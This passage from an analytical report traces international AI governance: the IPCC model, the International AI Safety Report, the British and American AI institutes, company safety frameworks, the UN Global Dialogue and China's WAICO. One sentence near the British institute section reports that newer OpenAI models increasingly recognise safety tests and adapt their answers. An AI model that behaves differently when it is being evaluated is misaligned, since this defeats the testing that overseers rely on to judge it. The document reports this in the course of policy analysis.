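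Governments have the most control over the summary for policymakers at the front of each report. Scientists draft the summary and revise it after written comments. Delegates then meet the scientists, usually for about a week, and go through it line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the report's chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence about human influence on the climate. The draft called the influence "appreciable", and the delegates settled on "discernible".

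A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC report cannot easily dispute it in the climate talks. Negotiators also rely on the panel's technical work. The Kyoto Protocol required countries to estimate their emissions by methods the IPCC had accepted, and to use its figures for comparing different gases. The panel would therefore have been hard to close even when governments lost interest in its warnings.

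But line-by-line approval also lets governments decide which findings get this status. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries by income from a summary because some governments feared the groupings could become the basis for new obligations. The figures stayed in the longer report. The dispute over Annex I thus affected what the panel could tell negotiators in its most widely read pages. Even after governments approved the summary of another IPCC report in 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the climate conference two months later.

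### A scientific report without government approval

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak named the IPCC as the inspiration for a global panel of AI experts nominated by the countries attending. The resulting *International AI Safety Report* has a panel of nominees but, unlike IPCC reports, doesn't need government approval. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the writers had full discretion over the content, and the nominees gave only technical feedback. Outside specialists review the early drafts. The nominees then comment on a combined draft, as do a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations, and the writers use the comments they find appropriate.

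This arrangement lets the writers describe disagreements that diplomats might have tried to play down. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that some experts thought severe risks were decades away while others expected them within a few years. But no government has accepted any particular sentence, so diplomats can ignore the report more easily than an IPCC summary.

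In 2026, the United States declined to support the report's second edition, although it had backed the first and commented on drafts of the second. The report still came out on time, which shows the advantage of the looser procedure. Under the IPCC's rules, an American objection could have held up the summary.

The report has also kept to a regular schedule. An interim version by 75 experts appeared for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 96 experts contributed to the full edition of January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Two short updates followed that autumn, and AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* announced the second. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

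The advisory panel's membership has stayed closer to the Bletchley group of countries than the summits' has. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. The list includes all 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration at the summit except the United States. The other two are Mexico and New Zealand, which both signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Meanwhile, the summits grew to about 100 countries. The panel is a clear case of the first meeting's guest list outlasting the meeting, though perhaps nobody pressed for a wider panel because its members only comment.

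The report has moved back towards the first agenda. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped these to focus on risks at the frontier of AI, citing the Bletchley declaration, although it still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues wanted the report to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that safety and security were "critical priorities". Later that month he was collecting signatures for a declaration that did not explicitly mention risks.

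Governments other than Britain's make some use of the report. An Australian government page, *International AI safety report 2026*, presents the findings and names Australia's panel member and four Australian organisations that contributed. But the report depends mainly on Britain. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says the British government commissioned it and that its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition names 14 secretariat staff, nine at that institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. If Britain stopped paying, no treaty or international organisation would oblige anyone to continue the report, whereas the IPCC belongs to nearly every government in the world.

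### The British and American institutes

As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, which Sunak's government announced in the spring of 2023. The taskforce was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the adoption of safe and reliable models. In June the government announced the Bletchley summit, moved the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was an entrepreneur who had publicly warned against a race to build AI as capable as people. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and the United States announced its own institute in the same week.

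| Date | British body | American body |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | None |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | None |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Same name |
| June 2025 | Same name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Autumn 2026 | Same name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

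The British institute started with much more money than its American counterpart, which received about $10 million from Congress in its first year. It used its budget to hire researchers from leading AI companies, who could run tests as soon as a company gave them access to a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected such a government body to go badly wrong, but found that it moved as fast as a start-up. In October 2024 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged Congress to keep the American institute. Donald Trump's election the next month made the institute's future uncertain.

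Both bodies were renamed in 2025 without the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit and said the institute would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. Ritchie and colleagues think the government may have wanted to match Washington's language more closely, and that the institute's basic objectives stayed the same. They quote Kara Frederick, later a special assistant to Trump, who called the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles".

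The American change looked similar at first. The Trump administration had left the institute out of the Paris summit, but Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. The final name dropped "safety". According to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still checking models for weaknesses. FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same".

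### Two institutes in late 2026

A year later the American centre lost two directors in a row. The first, Collin Burns, left in April 2026 after less than a week. Officials had pushed Burns out because of past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then took over temporarily (Bennet 2026).

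The centre's third name came from an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the Department of Commerce, Trump had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reports that critics fear the centre could soften its findings on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the industry.

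The centre still has an official role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. But outsiders can no longer judge its work from published results.

The British institute continues to test the newest models and publish its findings. On 1 December 2026 it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the researchers had not planted a way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168.

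This is close to the job the government gave the institute in 2023, which was to prevent surprise at rapid advances in AI. It also depends on the companies' cooperation, since the public cannot normally use a model with its safeguards removed. The tests are becoming harder to trust. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* summarises reports that OpenAI's newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers. It also summarises reports that the institute has warned British policymakers that methods for monitoring models are advancing too slowly.

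The institutes' international network has changed less than the American centre. The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul agreed to link their institutes, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists them as the network's members. By the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy were not among the founding members. The members have since run joint tests, including tests of AI agents. In December 2025 they too dropped "safety" from the name, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

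### What companies promised in Seoul

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout development and before release. Each agreed to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it promised not to develop or release the model. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks covering these points before the Paris summit in February 2025. They could choose their own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

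Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so a large minority of the signatories apparently did not. The British institute helped with the frameworks. In November 2024, it and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference in California where researchers and company staff discussed how to write them.

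In an independent review, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which model capabilities would make them pause development. The second omission is especially important here because the promise to stop was the strongest part of the Seoul text.

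These scores partly reflect the standard used, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to measure how their systems fail, and a young industry would look poor beside them even if it were trying hard. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 also gave low grades. No company received more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

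The commitments have still been useful to people outside the companies. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing full safety information, which the company denied. Without the Seoul text, the parliamentarians would have had to argue from general principles. Lawmakers have also taken up the idea of a safety framework. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to maintain one.

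Companies have therefore kept writing frameworks after interest in them faded at the summits. The practice was likely to last because companies have staff who maintain their frameworks, and dropping one would attract criticism. The thresholds are easier to change, since a company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

### Would governments have built them anyway?

Belfield wrote in 2024 that "governments' profound national security concerns" had driven the new rules and institutes, particularly the fear that AI would help people make cyber-weapons or biological weapons. If so, the summits may deserve little credit for them, because a government that fears such weapons will want to test models with or without a summit declaration.

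The dates partly support this. Britain had funded its taskforce before it announced the summit. Velasco notes that the first institutes were announced ahead of the Bletchley meeting, and President Biden had already ordered developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before the Seoul deadline. The summits did not start any of this work, but they may have affected its direction, since Sunak's government turned the taskforce towards safety in the same month that it announced Bletchley. Those two decisions are hard to separate because the same people made both for similar reasons.

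The report and the network depended much more on the summits. Sunak had proposed the report a week before Bletchley, but it needed other governments to nominate experts, and the summit brought those governments together. National security does not explain the report well either. A government that wanted to know about dangerous AI abilities for its own defence would have little reason to publish the evidence or to ask China to nominate an adviser.

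Events in the United States in 2026 show that interest in national security does not necessarily protect a particular organisation. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI that summer to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed its abilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. It was thus intervening in model releases more forcefully than in 2023. Yet InternetUA notes that the centre did not play a leading part in the dispute over Anthropic's models, and that the White House did not name it among the agencies in a new cybersecurity programme that July. The government still wanted models tested, but it could use other offices to do this and did not have to publish the results.

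Britain had similar worries about security, and its institute kept its leading role and its public reports. Its larger budget and the researchers it had attracted probably helped, since a new government would have found them hard to replace. Politics also helped. Keir Starmer's government, which took office in July 2024, asked Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit, to write its AI plan, and the plan supported continued testing by the institute. Britain also still wanted to lead in AI safety. On the third test, whether a choice has outlived its original causes, the institute is therefore only moderate evidence of the first summit's influence.

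The surviving bodies are linked through the British institute, which houses most of the report's secretariat, coordinates the network and helped companies work on their frameworks. If a future British government lost interest, the report and the network could both weaken, much as the American centre has. The company frameworks are less vulnerable because some now have a basis in law.

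## Starting again in another forum

The bodies that came out of Bletchley and Seoul belong mostly to the governments invited there. A government that wasn't invited, or that dislikes how this group describes the problem, can press for changes in those bodies. It can also take the subject to another forum or set up a new one with allies. Governments have done both for decades, and have done so with AI since 2025.

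### Moving a subject or building a rival

*Regime Shifting* (2004), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, gave the first strategy its name. Regime shifting means trying to change existing rules by moving negotiations, lawmaking or standard-setting from one international body to another. Helfer's main example was intellectual property. In the 1980s the United States and other industrialised countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright, but the UN agency responsible had a large majority of developing countries and no real means of enforcement. The industrialised countries therefore took the subject to the world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The resulting 1994 agreement required members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents for 20 years, and a member that broke the rules could face trade sanctions.

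Developing countries and campaign groups then tried the same method for the opposite purpose, raising the issue of patents in bodies concerned with public health, biodiversity, crop genetics and human rights. None of these bodies could amend the trade agreement, but they produced arguments and texts that governments could bring back to the trade talks. In 2001 the trade organisation's members declared that the agreement should not stop countries from protecting public health. This made it politically easier for poor countries to override patents on medicines, though the 20-year patent term stayed.

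States dissatisfied with an institution can also create a rival one, as Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). One of their examples is the International Renewable Energy Agency. Germany and several other countries thought the International Energy Agency, which admits only OECD members, paid too little attention to wind and solar power, so in 2009 they founded a separate agency open to every UN member.

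Moving a subject to an existing forum is easier than creating a new one because the existing forum already has staff, members and a budget. The move is likely to work if that forum has authority over a neighbouring subject, if its membership or voting rules favour the states that want to move, and if the states whose cooperation they need will follow. The move also changes how the problem is described. A health agency, for instance, will treat a patent mainly as an obstacle to getting medicine.

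A new institution makes more sense if no existing body is suitable and the founders can pay for one. They can write the membership and voting rules to suit themselves, before any opponent has joined. But the institution may then lack the states that control what the founders want to govern.

### Dubai, 2012

Some governments that wanted more control over the internet tried and failed to shift its governance to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU suited them because each member state has one vote and companies have none. The attempt came in December 2012 at an ITU conference in Dubai, held to revise a 1988 treaty on how telephone companies connected and charged for international calls.

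Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and a few others drafted a proposal to give all governments equal rights to manage the internet, including the allocation of names and addresses. It would have moved much of the work of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to a UN agency. The proposal leaked, and its sponsors withdrew it. Some African and Arab governments also wanted large internet companies to pay for the traffic they sent over other countries' networks.

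The final treaty was much milder. It included a statement that it did not deal with the content of telecommunications, but also new articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages. A nonbinding resolution attached to it invited governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU. The ITU's head had promised that the conference would work by consensus. But late one night the chair asked delegations to show whether they supported the resolution, found a majority in favour and declared it adopted, while insisting that this had not been a vote. Delegations then held an actual vote on a sentence in the preamble about states' access to telecommunications, after which the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

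Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai and 55 did not. The signatories included Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Indonesia and most Arab states. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the members of the European Union refused. Governments had divided in a similar way in September 2005, during preparations for the UN information society summit, when China moved to block consideration of a campaign group's accreditation. India, however, supported China's motion in 2005 but did not sign in Dubai.

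The revised treaty came into force in 2015 for the countries that had accepted it, while the rest kept to the 1988 text. Two later groups of experts could not agree on whether to revise it again. The ITU did not gain control of internet names and addresses, and in 2016 the United States handed its own oversight role to ICANN's community rather than to governments. The supporters had found a forum where they had a majority, but most of the organisations that ran the system were in countries that refused to go along with them.

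### The UN mandate on AI

The United Nations' work on AI is a new start, and its early choices can be checked as they are made. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. They negotiated the details in New York from January to August 2025. According to the UN General Assembly's record, members adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote on 26 August.

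The resolution describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a platform for discussion among governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Under that purpose it lists seven subjects:

1. safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
2. gaps in countries' capacity, including computing power and skills;
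3. the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
4. compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance;
5. human rights;
6. transparency, accountability and human oversight;
7. open-source software, open data and open models.

This list is far broader than Bletchley's, and nearly every government can find its own concern on it. But safety appears on it as one means to development, which was a secondary theme at Bletchley, a meeting about safety.

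Military uses of AI are excluded from the work of the panel and the Dialogue, and the exclusion became stricter from draft to draft over the summer of 2025. The second draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the earlier compact. In the third, which came out on 24 June according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. In the fourth, from July, the work of the panel and the Dialogue was "limited to" non-military AI, and the Assembly kept that wording. Governments therefore closed this question nearly a year before the first session. Military AI is still handled through separate General Assembly resolutions and, for autonomous weapons, the talks in Geneva.

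The Dialogue has few powers. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN meeting. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the work from existing resources and asked donors to pay for travel from poorer countries.

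The forum's future is not secure either. The resolution calls for annual meetings but names places only for 2026 and 2027, and it lets the Assembly reconsider the arrangement when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. The Internet Governance Forum also began with a temporary mandate, but that mandate ran for five years.

### The first session in Geneva

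In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* predicted that the first session would "set the tone, scope, and ambition" of the whole process. It called for six results from the first two sessions, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, and warned against two days of scripted national statements. The resolution had already largely fixed the scope by then, but the tone and ambition were still open.

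Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the session on 6 and 7 July 2026. Estimates of attendance vary widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 from over 100 countries. Even the lowest country count is more than three times the 28 at Bletchley.

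The organisers grouped the seven subjects into four themes, which the UN's page for the Dialogue lists as opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. They put open models under AI divides, which suits countries that want cheap technology they can adapt. If open models had been placed under safety, the discussion would have included what happens when anyone can copy a powerful model and remove its safeguards.

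Each theme had its own plenary discussion. Government statements took up a good part of the meeting and ran over from the first day into the second. In a closing session, governments and others compared the many existing initiatives.

### Who wanted what

Before the session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Because every group responded to the same list of subjects, this is useful evidence on whether membership shapes an agenda. It suggests that a forum in which all governments have an equal voice will lean towards access and skills, whoever chairs it. The rankings do not show how strong these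 preferences were, and a government can put capacity-building first and still worry about safety.

Developing countries pressed mainly for access. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' main coalition, did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's and Turkey's national statements did not mention them either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Human rights had their own theme on the agenda, so a lack of room cannot explain why so many governments left them out.

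China's priorities overlap with those of the wider group. Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and a member of the scientific panel, told the session that developing countries lacked the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the session, Song recommended open-source AI as a way for them to meet local needs. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but the Chinese government has taken the same position in its own initiatives. China also has a commercial interest in open-source AI, since its leading models are mostly open. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes other countries' difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones.

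The United States was the most reluctant participant. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that no other country pushed back in this way. The United States still came to Geneva, but it sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

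Secretary-General António Guterres had the widest agenda. He asked for guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all data centres by 2030. According to the UN's transcript, a speaker on the second day recalled that Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Guterres also repeated an appeal for controls on autonomous weapons. The Dialogue has no mandate to discuss these, but the mandate restricted only what governments would work on, so a prominent speaker could still raise them.

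According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; divides in infrastructure and skills determine who benefits; human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The four areas do not include baselines for frontier models or the evaluation framework that the NYU centre had proposed.

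### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may affect the agenda more than the Dialogue's own rules do. Its 40 members serve for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them. The UN (2026) counted more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

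The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It wrote the first in about three months and presented it in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. The length of software task that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also argued that the AI divide is about who can influence the technology's development, not only who can use it.

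Some people who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues thought the report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Scientists thus brought safety, Bletchley's original subject, into a development forum several months after the governments in New Delhi had left it out of their declaration. Bengio's role in both reports makes the connection to Bletchley easy to see, but the panel would probably have covered safety under any competent chair, because the resolution called for an assessment of risks as well as opportunities.

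### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has also built its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it lies outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of the initiative President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

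Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and South Africa were among the first signatories. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to China Central Television. Xinhua reported 38 founding members by 9 November. The standing committee of China's national legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, making China the first country to do so. The agreement needs three ratifications to come into force.

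Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Like the UN Dialogue, the organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, building capacity, aligning standards and encouraging open-source development. A government gives up little by joining. Chinese state television listed capacity-building as the first priority and promised that membership would not limit members' dealings with others or unnecessarily constrain their AI development.

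The organisation's council, on which all members sit, decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. This is essentially the rule that the climate convention's members have failed to adopt since 1995. With all 38 founding members present and voting, 26 votes would carry a decision and 13 could block one, so China has no formal veto. The founders could agree on this rule because governments likely to object had stayed away. China may also feel it can manage without a veto because it is the organisation's host and main sponsor, and the other members want its technology.

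Opinions differ on how much the organisation will matter. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues held saw it mainly as an exercise in appearances, without clear commitments. They also said it had no Western and few African members. The claim about African members is doubtful, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the first 29 signatories, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania have since signed. Magliveras takes the organisation more seriously and thinks UN bodies might find it hard to ignore any binding rules it might write, partly because the UN is not planning a treaty of its own.

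### Who gains from having several forums?

By late 2026 governments could discuss AI in at least five settings with quite different starting points: the summits, the UN, WAICO, Pax Silica (an American initiative of December 2025 on supply chains), and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 and Canada and Japan have signed it.

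| Forum | Who takes part | Main subject at the start | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Those the host invites | Risks of frontier AI | Voluntary declarations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members and other groups | Development and digital divides | Co-chairs' summary |
| WAICO | States that join, with the council's approval | Capacity-building and access | Decisions by consensus or a two-thirds vote |
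| Pax Silica | Partners of the United States | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Nonbinding declarations, some funding |
| Council of Europe treaty | European and other states | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding obligations |

Each forum's first subject is close to what its founders wanted. Creating more forums has therefore let governments with different priorities each obtain a favourable agenda, without making any single agenda more open. Most developing countries still gain from this, because about 165 governments had no place at Bletchley and all of them now have one at the UN.

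Countries can also join more than one forum. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A country in this position can take American chips and Chinese training programmes, and mention each partner when bargaining with the other.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that strong states benefit most from having many narrow forums, and prefer them, because weaker states then find it harder to form lasting coalitions and a strong state can leave a forum that stops serving it. American policy on AI fits this argument fairly well. The United States sent an adviser to the UN session, where it would have been one voice among 163 delegations, but less than two weeks earlier it had hosted the Pax Silica summit, which produced a statement on AI opportunity that 34 other countries signed.

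The argument applies less well to the UN Dialogue, which was created even though the strongest AI power disliked it. The United States could limit what the Dialogue achieves by participating only partly, but it did not choose the topics. Developing countries also kept their coalition together there, but moving the discussion to the UN did not move the resources. Most of the computing power is still in the United States, which rejects global governance, much as the root of the domain name system was there in 2012. The comparison is limited because the supporters in Dubai wanted to take control of a resource, while most governments in Geneva were asking for a share of one. China, or an American company looking for customers, may be quite willing to give them a share.

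It is harder to find another forum for subjects that no founder wants. The UN Dialogue and WAICO both exclude military AI, and the summits have largely avoided it, so a government that wants to discuss it has to go back to the slow talks on autonomous weapons or to the General Assembly. Common tests for frontier models face a similar problem. Guterres raised them at the UN, where the United States resists anything like global rules. WAICO has no Western members, so it includes no government that could compel the leading American developers to take part. The summits had the necessary participants but stopped pursuing common tests.

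The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will give a better idea of how strongly the first one shaped the agenda. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which goes further than the 2026 summary. The setting again favours development, because the session will be held alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the development goals. If safety still becomes a priority there, the panel's evidence will have counted for more than the governments' first ranking. Switzerland's AI summit follows in Geneva in June, so a government that fails to get a subject onto the list in New York can try again there.
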